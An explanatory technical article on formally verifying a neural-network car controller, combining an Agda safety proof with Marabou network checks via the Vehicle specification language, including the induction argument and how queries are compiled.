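# Combining Agda proofs with neural network verification: what the result guarantees about a learned controller

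## A learned controller, a proof assistant and a network verifier

Combining Agda proofs with neural network verification uses two kinds of program to prove that a machine controlled by a neural network stays safe. A proof assistant, such as Agda, checks a mathematical proof that the whole machine is safe if its controller has a certain property. A network verifier, such as Marabou, then checks that the particular network has that property. Together, the two results imply that a mathematical model of the machine never enters a state that its designers have ruled out.

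The method belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove properties of programs. A proof that a car stays on the road covers every combination of wind and sensor error within stated limits, while a test drive covers only the conditions that occurred during it. Computer scientists have been proving ordinary software correct for decades, but neural networks are hard to verify with the same methods. Combining proofs about software with proofs about neural networks is recent, and Vehicle, the main tool for doing so, dates from 2022.

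### The controller and the two tools

A learned controller is a trained neural network that turns sensor readings into control actions, for instance the last two measurements of a car's position into a change of sideways velocity. The network is a very long formula. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a simple fixed function, and its output becomes the next layer's input. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough on the training data. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, call the result "sub-symbolic", because no part of it corresponds to a concept such as distance or speed. Someone proving a fact about a network can't go through it routine by routine, as they could with ordinary control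 software, because it has no routines.

A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a formal proof written by a person. Examples include Agda, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Agda is also a programming language, in which a proof is a program whose type is the theorem. In most languages, a type describes a kind of data. For example, a function of type "number to text" takes a number and returns text, and the compiler rejects a version that returns anything else. Agda's types can also mention particular values, so there is a type of lists of length 5, and a type whose members are the proofs that 2 ≤ 3. A statement therefore becomes a type, and proving it means writing a program that produces a member of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. A proof of "for all x, P(x)" is a function that takes any x and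 returns a proof of P(x). Agda checks that the program has its declared type and that it finishes on every input, since a program that loops forever could otherwise be accepted as a proof of anything.

A network verifier is an automatic solver. The user gives it a file containing a trained network and a list of inequalities on the network's inputs and outputs, and it decides whether any input, together with the resulting output, satisfies all of them. To show that a network never does some harmful thing, the user writes inequalities that describe the harm and has the solver look for an instance. If none exists, the network is free of that harm throughout the input region, which testing could not show because the region contains infinitely many points.

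Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022), in *Vehicle*, trace interest in such solvers to the 2014 discovery of adversarial attacks, small changes to an input that cause large errors in a network's output. One of the first solvers, Reluplex, established several properties of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Daggitt and colleagues (2022) sort the solvers into two families. Marabou belongs to the first, which is sound and complete. When it finishes, it has either proved the property or found a real counterexample. Faster solvers pass whole ranges of values through the network and track the ranges that can come out. They are sound but not complete. When such a solver fails to prove a property, the user cannot tell whether the network violates it or the ranges were too coarse. Ranges also cannot settle an inequality that mixes inputs and outputs. The car example needs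 such an inequality, and the Vehicle project began with Marabou in order to handle properties of this kind. The two families have since become less distinct. Daggitt and colleagues (2026) describe range-based solvers that recover completeness by splitting the problem into smaller and smaller cases.

### The car in the cross-wind

The standard example comes from *The Use of a Formal Simulator to Verify a Simple Real Time Control Program*, a 1990 paper by Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Strother Moore. The Vehicle papers keep its road and wind, with some modifications, but replace its controller, an ordinary program, with a neural network.

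A car travels along a straight road 6 units wide. Its position, measured sideways from the centre line, must stay between −3 and 3. A wind blows across the road, and the car has an imperfect sensor for its own position. Time advances in steps, and at each step four things happen in order:

1. The wind speed shifts, up or down, by at most 1.
2. The car moves sideways by its own sideways velocity plus the new wind speed.
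3. The sensor measures the new position, with an error of at most 0.25.
4. The controller takes this reading and the reading from the step before and returns a number, which the car adds to its sideways velocity.

The car starts in the middle of the road, in still air, with no sideways velocity. The change in wind speed from one step to the next is limited, but the wind speed itself and the car's velocity are not. If the wind strengthened by 1 at every step for a hundred steps, it would then push the car 100 units sideways per step, and the car would need a sideways velocity of nearly −100 to stay in place. The controller can't measure the wind directly, but the difference between two successive position readings gives the car's actual sideways movement, including the wind's effect, up to sensor error.

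The theorem to prove is that if the wind never shifts by more than 1 per step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25, the car never leaves the road. In Agda it takes one line:

`finalState-onRoad : ∀ xs → All ValidObservation xs → OnRoad (finalState xs)`

Here `xs` is a list with one observation per step, each recording how far the wind shifted and how wrong the sensor was. Read as the type of a program, the line describes a function that takes any such list and evidence that every entry respects the two limits, and returns evidence that the car's final position is within 3 of the centre. Because the list can have any length, the theorem holds after any number of steps, which makes it an unbounded-time guarantee.

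The proof, an induction over the list, works for every controller that meets a single condition. Write x for the current reading, y for the previous one and f(x, y) for the controller's output. The condition is that

whenever |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |f(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

The number 3.25 is the half-width of the road plus the largest sensor error, so the condition covers every reading that a car still on the road could receive. It requires the controller's output to stay within 1.25 of y − 2x. For example, if the current reading x is 1 and the previous reading y is 0.5, the car is drifting outwards, and the controller must return a value between −2.75 and −0.25, which steers the car back towards the middle.

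The expression y − 2x meets the condition, so one line of arithmetic could steer this car. Daggitt and colleagues (2022) implemented the controller as a three-layer network with more than 20,000 nodes, a size they call "complete overkill" for the task. They think a more realistic controller would have further aims, such as passing through waypoints or avoiding certain regions, and therefore more inputs, while the statement of the theorem would stay the same. The example tests the method but gives no evidence that learned controllers are useful.

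### The combined argument

Daggitt and colleagues (2026) write a system with a learned controller as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the conventional software around it, and W is a model of the world in which both operate. For the car, W contains the wind, the sideways motion and the sensor, while S would be the few instructions that store the last reading and add the network's output to the velocity. The Agda model combines W and S in one function, which computes the next state of everything. In a June 2026 talk, *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, Daggitt cites *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) for the decomposition.

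Let Φ be the system property, here that the car never leaves the road, and let ψ be the controller property, here the condition with the 3.25 and the 1.25. The goal is Φ(W(S(N))), and it follows from two premises:

- ψ(N)
- for all f, ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f)))

The combined argument gets from these premises to the goal by a trivial logical step. Substituting N for f in the second premise gives an implication, and the first premise satisfies its condition. This division is useful because each premise can be proved separately. The second is a theorem about an arbitrary function f, and its proof may assume nothing about f except ψ, so the person writing the proof in Agda never has to look at a weight. The first concerns only the network and doesn't involve the road or the passage of time, so a solver can handle it. Most networks in service are trained further as new data come in, and each time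 only ψ(N) needs checking again, because the proof about the car still holds.

The hard part is choosing ψ. It has to be strong enough to support the system proof, weak enough that a network can be trained to satisfy it, and in a form that some solver can handle. The car's condition meets these requirements because it is linear in the readings and the output. A suitable ψ is hard to write down for a controller that works from camera images. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) say in *Vehicle* that the method does not easily apply to computer vision or language, where clear criteria of correctness are missing.

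The two-premise form also passes over a conversion. Networks learn best when their inputs lie in a small standard range, so engineers seldom feed them metres or degrees directly. An embedding function e converts the physical quantities into the numbers that the network takes in, and an unembedding function u converts the output back. For the car, e sends a reading x to (x + 4)/8, which maps the range from −4 to 4 onto the range from 0 to 1, and a reading of 3.25 enters the network as 0.90625. The function u leaves the output as it is. What steers the car is therefore the composite u ∘ N ∘ e, and ψ is a statement about that composite, in metres. The solver works on the bare network. It needs a different statement, ξ, the query property, which expresses the same demand in the network's own normalised numbers. The argument now takes three lemmas:

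1. for all f, ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f)))
2. for all g, ξ(g) implies ψ(u ∘ g ∘ e)
3. ξ(N)

Together they give Φ(W(S(u ∘ N ∘ e))), which is the safety of the system with this network and its conversions in place.

Daggitt and colleagues (2025) present this three-lemma form with other letters, and their Φ has a different meaning from the Φ in the 2026 paper. The symbols above follow the 2026 paper, with ξ added for the property given to the solver.

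| Meaning | Symbol | Daggitt and colleagues (2025) | Daggitt and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System property | Φ | Ψ | Φ |
| Controller property, in physical units | ψ | Φ | ψ |
| Query property, in network inputs and outputs | ξ | Ξ | no separate symbol |
| Network | N | f | N |
| Everything around the controller | W(S(·)) | s(·) | W(S(·)) |

Lemma 2 is routine for a car with two inputs, but Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue that in general neither kind of tool can handle it. Network verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary computation in the embedding, or about discrete categorical inputs. In a proof assistant, a person would have to write out ξ by hand and reason about it, and ξ grows with the number of network inputs, possibly to tens of thousands. They named this lack of a practical method the embedding gap. They report that the usual workaround was to write the specification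 three times, for the training software, the solver and the proof assistant, and to judge by eye that the three versions agreed.

That judgement is easy to get wrong. If the solver's version listed the two sensor readings in the opposite order from Agda's, both proofs could succeed and the car could still leave the road. The 2022 paper by Daggitt and colleagues contains a similar error. A printed intermediate version of the car's specification requires a reading to be at least 3.25 and at most −3.25, which is impossible. A solver given that query would find no counterexample for any network, and a careless user would take the result for a proof. The error looks like a misprint rather than a fault in the tool, but copying a specification by hand can easily introduce errors of this kind.

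### Why one tool does not do both jobs

Writing the network out inside the proof assistant and proving everything there would be simpler, because nothing would have to pass between programs, but so far this has worked only for small networks. Bagnall and Stewart (2019), in *Certifying the True Error*, used Coq to prove generalisation bounds for networks trained to recognise handwritten characters. Such a bound limits, with a stated probability, how much worse a network does on new data than on the data at hand, but it does not guarantee good behaviour on every input. According to Daggitt and colleagues (2022), the networks in this work and in one other Coq formalisation had only 10 or 20 nodes. Desmartin, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022), in *CheckINN*, wrote a library that formalises neural networks in the prover Imandra, and Brucker and Stell (2023) did comparable work for classification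 networks in Isabelle/HOL. By 2025, according to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network verified purely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons or a few thousand weights, compared with up to millions of neurons for specialised solvers.

These sizes may have grown since. They were also reported by researchers with another tool to offer, though two of them, Daggitt and Komendantskaya, co-wrote CheckINN and had tried this approach themselves. The reasons for the sizes seem unlikely to go away soon. Proof assistants use a great deal of memory to represent even small networks, and their strength is modular reasoning, which is little help with a network that has no meaningful modules. Daggitt and colleagues (2026) add that PyTorch, a standard library for building networks, has some 3,500 operators, whereas the earlier formalisations in Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra supported three.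 That gap hardly matters for a small controller made of weighted sums and one fixed function. The objection about training matters more. A network seldom acquires the controller property from data alone, so the specification has to guide the training as well, and Daggitt and colleagues know of no proof assistant that connects to training software.

A purely automatic approach has a different limit. A network verifier alone checks properties of a single pass through the network, while the car's safety depends on an endless series of passes, with wind acting on the car between them. Reachability tools extend the automatic approach to this series. They start from the set of possible initial states and compute a set that is certain to contain every state the system could occupy one step later, then repeat the process from that set. If none of the first n sets touches the forbidden region, the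 system is safe for n steps. CORA, JuliaReach, NNV and Verisig all work on systems with learned controllers, and an annual competition, ARCH-COMP, compares tools of this type. Researchers used Verisig to show that an autonomous racing car with a learned controller stays at least 30 centimetres from the walls, although according to Daggitt and colleagues (2022) the tool could handle only networks of about 100 neurons.

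The guarantee, however, usually stops at step n. Daggitt and colleagues (2026) say that n rarely exceeds a few hundred, and that performance falls off quickly as the horizon or the system grows. A reachability tool could in principle give an unbounded-time guarantee if at some step it found no states that it had not already covered. In the plain form of the method, this never happens with the cross-wind car, because the wind speed may rise by 1 at every step and new states keep appearing. The sum of wind speed and velocity does stay bounded, and a proof assistant lets a person build an unbounded-time proof on that fact. That person must notice the fact, find ψ and write the induction, whereas a reachability tool would run by itself. For a manoeuvre that lasts a few seconds, the bounded guarantee may well be enough.

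Daggitt and colleagues (2026) know of one other attempt to verify such systems by splitting the problem in two, and it predates Vehicle. Samuel Teuber and colleagues proved the system half in KeYmaera X, a prover for systems with continuous motion, and the network half with a solver named NCubeV. Their results were unbounded in time. Splitting the problem is not enough by itself, however, because both halves must use the same property. No program checked this in the earlier work, where the halves were joined by a "manual pen-and-paper composition". Teuber is a co-author of the 2026 paper, so that description comes from someone who worked on the earlier proof.

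### Vehicle

Vehicle is a specification language with a compiler. The user writes the controller property once, in physical units, together with the embedding, and the compiler translates it for the other tools. Daggitt and colleagues (2022) presented the first version, which connected Marabou to Agda and proved the theorem about the car. The network stays in a file in ONNX, a common format for exchanging trained networks, and the Agda code contains only a typed function with the verified property. Daggitt and colleagues described the 20,000-node controller as an advance of three orders of magnitude over earlier proofs about neural networks in proof assistants. That comparison is fair as a measure of what can now be proved about a system, but the figure reflects the size of network that Marabou can verify, since the nodes are never represented in Agda.

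The 2025 paper by Daggitt and colleagues added the analysis of the embedding gap and a third translation, into a loss function. Training tries to make a loss function small. This one grows as the network violates the specification more severely, so training pushes the network towards the property before the solver checks for it. The solver's check is still necessary because this training does not guarantee that the finished network has the property.

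In 2026 Daggitt and colleagues extended Vehicle's output to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proved the car theorem in all four proof assistants. Each new connection took fewer than 1,000 lines of code inside Vehicle, compared with about 60,000 for the links to training and verification. The developers had started with Agda because they knew it well, but they do not recommend it as the best choice for physical systems because its standard library has no agreed representation of the real numbers. Their second case study, a device that doses an antibiotic, uses Rocq. Daggitt lists an industrial research laboratory and the company behind Imandra among Vehicle's users outside the project, and a drone controller and a network intrusion detector among its applications there.

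Vehicle automates the pen-and-paper step of connecting the network's verified property to the Agda proof, but Agda does not check the whole argument. It accepts the property from Vehicle without a proof, and Vehicle in turn relies on Marabou's result. Daggitt and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this enlarges the trusted base, the software and assumptions that must be right for the conclusion to follow. They consider the risk of a mismatch between Vehicle's language and the prover's low, because Vehicle's language is deliberately small.

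### The premises of a claim about a physical car

Even with all of that in order, the theorem in Agda is about a car in a model. Someone who wants to conclude that a physical car with this network on board will stay on a physical road relies on six premises, and the falsity of any one of them is enough to break the inference:

1. Every controller with property ψ keeps the modelled car on the road, for any number of steps. This is the lemma proved in Agda.
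2. The query property ξ, which the solver receives in normalised numbers, implies the controller property ψ in metres.
3. The statement about the network that enters Agda is the one that the solver established, and it concerns the same network file.
4. When the solver reports that no counterexample exists, none exists.
5. The network that runs in the car, on its own hardware and with rounded arithmetic, behaves as the solver's mathematical version of it does, or at least closely enough for ψ to survive the difference.
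6. The real wind, sensor and car behave as the model assumes, which includes the limits of 1 on the wind's shift and 0.25 on the sensor's error.

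## The Agda proof: why the car stays on the road

Agda proves premise 1, that any controller that satisfies ψ keeps the modelled car on the road. The proof needs only school algebra, and most of it is one cancellation that removes the wind speed and the car's velocity from the formula for the next position. Four small errors remain, and their limits add up to exactly 3, half the width of the road.

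### The model in Agda

A record type in Agda bundles several named values. `State` has four, all rational numbers: `windSpeed`, `position`, `velocity` and `sensor`, the latest reading. `Observation` has two, `windShift` and `sensorError`, and represents what the surroundings do in one step. The function `nextState` takes an observation `o` and a state `s` and computes the next state in four lines:

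| Agda | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `newWindSpeed = windSpeed s + windShift o` | The wind speed changes by the shift. |
| `newPosition = position s + velocity s + newWindSpeed` | The car moves sideways by its own velocity plus the new wind speed. |
| `newSensor = newPosition + sensorError o` | The new reading is the new position plus the sensor's error. |
| `newVelocity = velocity s + controller newSensor (sensor s)` | The controller takes the new reading and the old one, and the car adds its output to the velocity. |

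The second line adds speeds to a distance, which makes sense only if each step lasts one unit of time. Vehicle's tutorial *Exporting to Agda* gives the sensor error in metres and the wind in metres per second, so each step there lasts one second.

The function `finalState xs = foldr nextState initialState xs` computes the car's state after a list of observations. It starts from a state in which all four values are 0 and applies `nextState` once per observation. Because `foldr` works from the end of the list to the front, the first entry is the most recent observation and the rest are earlier ones. This order suits induction, which requires a proof for the empty list and a proof that if the result holds for a list, it still holds when one more observation is added to the front.

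Two definitions supply the limits:

`ValidObservation o = | sensorError o | ≤ 0.25 × | windShift o | ≤ 1`

`OnRoad s = | position s | ≤ 3`

The sign × means "and". In Agda, a proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of each. The theorem `finalState-onRoad`, which is built from these two definitions, is stated only for the final state, but it covers the earlier ones too. If the car could be off the road after 7 steps of a 20-step drive, the list of observations from those 7 steps would be a counterexample to the theorem.

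### From the next position to ψ

Some controllers let the car leave the road. If a controller always returns 0 and the wind strengthens by 1 at every step, the car's position is 1, then 3, then 6. The proof therefore needs an assumption about the controller, and we can find that assumption by looking one step ahead.

With an exact sensor, the current reading x minus the previous reading y would be the car's last sideways movement. If neither the wind nor the car's velocity changed, the car would move by the same amount again and arrive at x + (x − y), or 2x − y. To bring it to the centre line instead, the controller should change the velocity by the opposite amount, y − 2x. A trained network won't hit that value exactly, so write its output as

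controller(x, y) = y − 2x + e

where e is the network's deviation from the ideal. In these terms, ψ requires |e| < 1.25 whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the centre.

To see what this does to the car, let p be its current position and q its previous one, and let m and k be the sensor errors in the current and previous readings, so that x = p + m and y = q + k. Let v be the velocity before the controller's latest correction, h the current wind speed and d the next wind shift. The model gives

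next position = p + (v + y − 2x + e) + h + d

and, after substituting for x and y and collecting terms,

next position = (q + v + h) − p − 2m + k + e + d.

The sum in brackets is the calculation that took the car from its previous position q to its current position p. It equals p, so it cancels with −p and leaves

next position = −2m + k + e + d.

The next position therefore depends on the last two sensor errors, the controller's latest deviation and the next wind shift, and on nothing else. However strong the wind has become, the car's velocity has already compensated for it. With every term at its limit and pushing the same way, the distance from the centre is

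0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3.

Since |e| is strictly below 1.25, the car stays inside the edge. Its next reading differs from its true position by at most 0.25, so the reading is within 3.25, the range in which ψ applies. The same calculation therefore works for the next step.

The first step needs its own argument because no earlier step brought the car to its starting position. The car starts with zero velocity in still air, so only the first wind shift moves it. That shift moves it by at most 1, and the first reading is at most 1.25. The formula holds from the second step on, with the initial reading of 0 treated as exact.

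Three steps with numbers show how close to the edge the car can come. Take the controller y − 2x + 1.2, which satisfies ψ but always errs by 1.2 in the same direction. Let the wind strengthen by 1 at every step and let the sensor alternate between its two extremes:

| Step | Wind speed | Position | Sensor error | Reading | Controller output | New velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.25 | 1.25 | −1.30 | −1.30 |
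| 2 | 2 | 1.70 | −0.25 | 1.45 | −0.45 | −1.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.95 | +0.25 | 3.20 | −3.75 | −5.50 |

At step 3 the model computes 1.70 − 1.75 + 3 = 2.95. The short formula also gives 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.2 + 1 = 2.95. If the wind rises once more, the car comes back to 1.45. With the same wind and sensor errors, the ideal controller, y − 2x, would have taken the car through positions 1, 0.5 and 1.75.

### The induction hypothesis

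For the Agda proof, this reasoning has to become a statement about a single state. "The car is on the road" is too weak. A car at 2.9 whose wind speed and velocity add up to 5 is on the road now and far off it one step later. A hypothesis that works has three parts:

- |position| ≤ 3
- |sensor − position| ≤ 0.25
- |position + velocity + windSpeed| < 2

The sum in the third part is the car's next position if the wind does not shift. In the initial state all the values are 0, so all three parts hold. Now suppose they hold for some state, which may be the initial one, and a valid observation follows. The new position differs from that sum by one wind shift, which is at most 1, so it is within 3. The new reading is within 0.25 of the new position. Both readings are therefore within 3.25, so ψ applies, and the new sum is −2m + k + e, the earlier formula without its wind term. Its size is below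 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 2, so all three parts hold again.

Daggitt and colleagues (2022) write that the theorem follows from "a suitable inductive hypothesis" about the state at each step, and they state the hypothesis only in the accompanying proof file. It may be worded differently from the one above, but any hypothesis that works must imply that the sum of position, velocity and wind speed stays within 2 of zero, because the wind speed can shift by 1 in either direction at the next step.

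The documentation of Imandra, an industrial prover, includes a proof about the controller from Boyer, Green and Moore's original 1990 problem. In that version every quantity is a whole number, the sensor makes no errors, and the controller receives only the signs of the current and previous positions. The invariant is a list of 13 "good" combinations of position with the sum of wind speed and velocity. At position 3, for instance, the sum must be −1, so that the car is already heading back, while at position 0 it may be −1, 0 or 1. With three possible wind shifts, the induction step has 39 cases, which a machine can check one by one. In all 13 combinations, position, wind speed and velocity add up to between −2 and 2, the same limit as in the version with rational numbers. The rational version has infinitely many states, so its invariant has to use inequalities instead of a list.

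### How the constants depend on one another

The numbers 0.25, 1, 1.25 and 3.25 are not independent choices. Let s be the largest sensor error, w the largest wind shift and b the tolerance that ψ allows the controller. On a road that extends 3 units to each side, the proof needs

3s + b + w ≤ 3

and it needs ψ to hold for all readings up to 3 + s. Sensor error counts three times because the ideal output contains the current reading twice and the previous reading once, and in the worst case the two errors have opposite signs.

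| Largest sensor error s | Largest wind shift w | Largest tolerance b | Readings ψ must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 | up to 3.00 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | up to 3.25 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 1.10 | up to 3.30 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | up to 3.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | up to 3.25 |

Raising the sensor's maximum error from 0.25 to 0.30 changes ψ in two places. The tolerance falls to 1.10 and the range of readings grows to 3.30, so a network that passed the old check must be checked again. If an engineer changed the sensor limit in Agda without updating ψ, the proof would fail, since 0.9 + 1.25 + 1 is more than 3.

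For these limits, the published tolerance of 1.25 is the largest that makes the lemma true, because with the wind and sensor errors from the worked example, the controller y − 2x + 1.3 puts the car at 3.05 on the third step. Daggitt and colleagues (2026) point out that the car example treats quantities such as the sensor error as the same for every car. Their later drug-dosing proof keeps the patient's values as parameters. The car proof could be generalized in the same way, with the inequality above as an assumption.

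### What the theorem covers

The theorem holds for every finite sequence of valid observations, including the worst case, and involves no probabilities. It guarantees only that the car stays within 3 of the centre. The state does not include forward speed, so the theorem implies nothing about whether the car moves along the road.

The proof also does not guarantee a comfortable ride. In a steady wind with an exact sensor, the formula reduces to next position = e, where e is the network's deviation. A network whose deviation alternated between 1.2 and −1.2 would satisfy ψ but move the car 2.4 units sideways at every step. If the deviation were a constant 1.2, the car would settle that far from the centre line. For the original controller, Imandra also proves that if the wind stays constant for at least four steps, the car returns to the centre line and stays there until the wind changes. A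 comparable theorem about the network would need a stronger ψ that requires the deviation to shrink to 0 near the centre.

A single invalid observation cancels the guarantee for the rest of the drive, because the theorem requires every entry of the list to be valid. The car can still recover in some cases, however. Suppose one gust shifts the wind by 1.5 but the next reading is still within 3.25. The formula for the following step no longer contains that gust, so the car is within 3 again. If the reading goes beyond 3.25, ψ puts no limit on the controller's output, and the car may end up anywhere. One sensor error of 0.5 can lead to such a reading, since with everything else at its limit the next position could reach 1 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3.5.

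A designer could prepare for such cases by having ψ cover readings up to 4. A gust of up to 1.75 might push the car as far out as 3.75, but the controller would bring it back onto the road at the next step. This recovery guarantee would be a different theorem from `finalState-onRoad`.

### Whether any controller satisfies ψ

A statement like "every f with ψ keeps the car on the road" would be true but useless if no f satisfied ψ. For the car, the function y − 2x satisfies ψ, since its deviation is always 0. A network can compute this function exactly with four units that replace negative numbers with 0, as the units in most networks do. A more complicated ψ may have no obvious example, and the practical test is then to train a network and see whether a solver can verify that it satisfies ψ.

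The opposite mistake is a ψ so weak that every controller satisfies it. The 2022 paper misprints a condition on readings as one that no reading can meet. If ψ contained that misprint, every function would satisfy ψ, including the one that always returns 0 and leaves the road on the third step. The lemma would then be false, so nobody could prove it in Agda. If ψ is too weak, the system proof fails, and if it is too strong, the solver's check of the network fails, so having both results for the same ψ rules out both mistakes.

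### How to find ψ, and how strict to make it

The published accounts cover only briefly how to find ψ. Vehicle's tutorial introduces it with the words "After analysing the system, it turns out". Slides published by the Topos Institute (2025) list finding ψ as the first step of the proof, and Daggitt describes this step in his 2026 talk as deriving ψ from Φ. According to Daggitt and colleagues (2025), the step usually takes deep expertise in the problem domain but no new method, since people who verify ordinary systems have decades of experience breaking proofs into parts.

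For the car, it takes expertise to notice that 2x − y predicts the next position. Once the controller's ideal output is known, the tolerance is 3 units minus 1 for the wind and 0.75 for the sensor, which leaves 1.25. In practice, people often find the controller's specification by attempting the proof first. They try the induction with an unspecified controller, get stuck at the step where the controller acts, and work out what would complete the proof. Automation can help at this stage. When people at Imandra put a deliberately flawed controller into the 1990 model, the prover refuted the safety theorem with a counterexample of three wind shifts of 1 in a row.

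A ψ found in this way is sufficient for safety but seldom necessary. Boyer, Green and Moore's original controller is provably safe in its own, error-free model, even though it receives only the signs of its inputs and cannot satisfy ψ. For readings x = 1 and y = −1, ψ requires an output between −4.25 and −1.75, and for x = 3 and y = −3 it requires one between −10.25 and −7.75. The signs are the same in both cases, so the controller must return the same number, which cannot lie in both ranges.

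The Agda model also has slack of this kind. Two successive readings near −3.25 can never occur, because the sensor errors needed to produce the first keep the next above roughly −1.75. A network that violated ψ only at x = y = −3.25 would therefore fail the check even though the car would still be safe. Excluding such pairs would let more networks pass, but it would make the property more complicated for people to read and for the solver to check.

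The tolerance involves a similar choice. At 1.25, ψ admits as many networks as the proof allows, but leaves no margin for wind shifts or sensor errors slightly larger than the model assumes, or for rounding in the network's arithmetic. A tolerance of 1.0 would leave a margin of 0.25, enough for wind shifts of up to 1.25 instead of 1, or for sensor errors of up to about 0.33, provided that ψ also covers the wider range of readings. If a network has already passed at 1.25, a designer can find its margin by repeating the check with smaller tolerances until it fails.

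## The network property: from metres to solver queries

The Agda proof needs ψ, a condition in metres, while Marabou checks ξ, a condition on the network's input and output values. Premise 2 of the combined argument is that ξ implies ψ. The car's conditions are short enough to compare by hand, but those for a network with thousands of inputs are not, so the user has to rely on Vehicle's compiler, which derives ξ from ψ.

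### The specification

The listing below states ψ and the embedding in Vehicle's language. It follows the version in Daggitt and colleagues (2025), with some names changed.

```
type Readings = Tensor Rat [2]
current  = 0
previous = 1

type Change = Tensor Rat [1]

@network
controller : Readings -> Change

normalise : Readings -> Readings
normalise r = forall i . (r ! i + 4.0) / 8.0

inRange : Readings -> Bool
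inRange r = -3.25 <= r ! current  <= 3.25 and
            -3.25 <= r ! previous <= 3.25

closeEnough : Readings -> Bool
closeEnough r = let out = controller (normalise r) ! 0 in
  -1.25 < out + 2 * r ! current - r ! previous < 1.25

@property
safe : Bool
safe = forall r . inRange r => closeEnough r
```

A `Tensor Rat [2]` is a list of two rational numbers, and `r ! current` is entry 0 of the list `r`. In `normalise`, `forall` applies the formula to each entry. In `safe`, it has its usual logical meaning, so the last line requires every pair of readings in range to lead to an output close enough to the ideal one.

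Declarations that begin with `@` connect the specification to things outside it. `@network` introduces the controller by its type alone, and the user supplies the ONNX file when running the compiler. `@property` marks a statement that the network must satisfy. `@parameter` introduces a value that the user supplies at compile time. The car's specification has no parameters, but if one replaced 1.25, an engineer could repeat the check with smaller tolerances without editing the file. `@dataset` brings in data too large to write out, such as a collection of images.

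Because a tensor's type includes its size, the compiler can reject some mistakes before any solver runs. The 2025 listing contains two such mistakes. It defines the index `currentPosition` but later uses `currentSensor`, and it declares that `safeOutput`, the counterpart of `closeEnough` above, takes the network's single output when it actually takes the pair of readings. According to *The Vehicle Tutorial* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2023), the type checker reports errors such as invalid indices and mismatched sizes. However, it would accept 3.52 in place of 3.25, because both constants have the same type.

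### The car's two queries

For the car, a little algebra closes the embedding gap. Write x0 and x1 for the network's inputs, which are the normalised current and previous readings, and y0 for its output. (The output y0 has nothing to do with y, the previous reading in metres.)

1. The property ψ concerns all readings, whereas Marabou looks for a single example. The compiler therefore negates ψ and asks for two readings within 3.25 of the centre for which f(x, y) + 2x − y is at least 1.25 or at most −1.25.
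2. All the inequalities in one of the car's queries must hold together, so the "or" produces two queries.
3. The embedding gives x0 = (x + 4)/8 and x1 = (y + 4)/8. Solving for the readings gives x = 8x0 − 4 and y = 8x1 − 4.
4. Substituting these into 2x − y gives 16x0 − 8x1 − 4. The 4 moves to the other side of each inequality, which turns 1.25 into 5.25 and −1.25 into 2.75.

| | In metres | In the network's numbers |
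|---|---|---|
| Range of both readings | −3.25 to 3.25 | 0.09375 to 0.90625 |
| Query for an output that is too low | f(x, y) + 2x − y ≤ −1.25 | y0 + 16x0 − 8x1 ≤ 2.75 |
| Query for an output that is too high | f(x, y) + 2x − y ≥ 1.25 | y0 + 16x0 − 8x1 ≥ 5.25 |

These queries match those that Daggitt and colleagues (2025) print as Vehicle's output, except that the printed query for a high output has both sides multiplied by −1, giving −16x0 + 8x1 − y0 ≤ −5.25. Every step above is reversible, so ψ holds exactly when neither query has a solution. For an ideal controller, y0 + 16x0 − 8x1 always equals 4, halfway between the two limits.

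In the 2022 version of the example, the network took its readings in metres, so the queries used the bounds −3.25 and 3.25 directly. Daggitt and colleagues (2022) could therefore connect Marabou to Agda without dealing with the conversion.

### Eliminating the physical variables

Step 3 is needed because the solver's language doesn't allow extra variables. Compilers for ordinary software usually target SMT-LIB, the standard language of general-purpose solvers, in which they can declare x and y and state the equations that link them to x0 and x1. VNN-LIB, the corresponding standard for network verifiers, allows only variables that represent a network's inputs and outputs. In *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024) give the example of a specification that feeds a network the sum and difference of two numbers, a0 and a1. The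 compiler has to solve x0 = a0 + a1 and x1 = a0 − a1 for a0 and a1, which it does by Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations. It then replaces a0 with (x0 + x1)/2 and a1 with (x0 − x1)/2 wherever they occur.

Fourier–Motzkin elimination removes variables that appear in inequalities but in no equation. Suppose an engineer wrote ψ in terms of the car's true position p, which the network never receives but which is within 3 of the centre and within 0.25 of the reading x. The method collects the lower bounds on p, −3 and x − 0.25, and the upper bounds, 3 and x + 0.25. A suitable p exists exactly when no lower bound exceeds an upper bound, which simplifies to −3.25 ≤ x ≤ 3.25, the range that the Agda proof requires.

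Daggitt and colleagues (2025) say that Vehicle uses both techniques. The algorithm in the VNN-LIB paper uses only equations and stops with an error if it cannot find one that determines a variable.

The work in Gaussian elimination can grow with the cube of the number of unknowns, so a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, a common test case, can require several hundred million steps. Daggitt and colleagues (2024) avoid most of this work by first looking for an equation that determines a whole tensor at once. If there is none, the compiler splits the tensor into rows and, if necessary, single entries. With networks of 100 to 6,000 inputs, compilation time grew in proportion to the number of inputs for two common kinds of property. When they forced the compiler to work entry by entry, it became impractically slow on the image-style property even for fairly small networks. The ten properties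 of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system compiled into 42 queries in about half a second. These times exclude solving the queries, which can take far longer.

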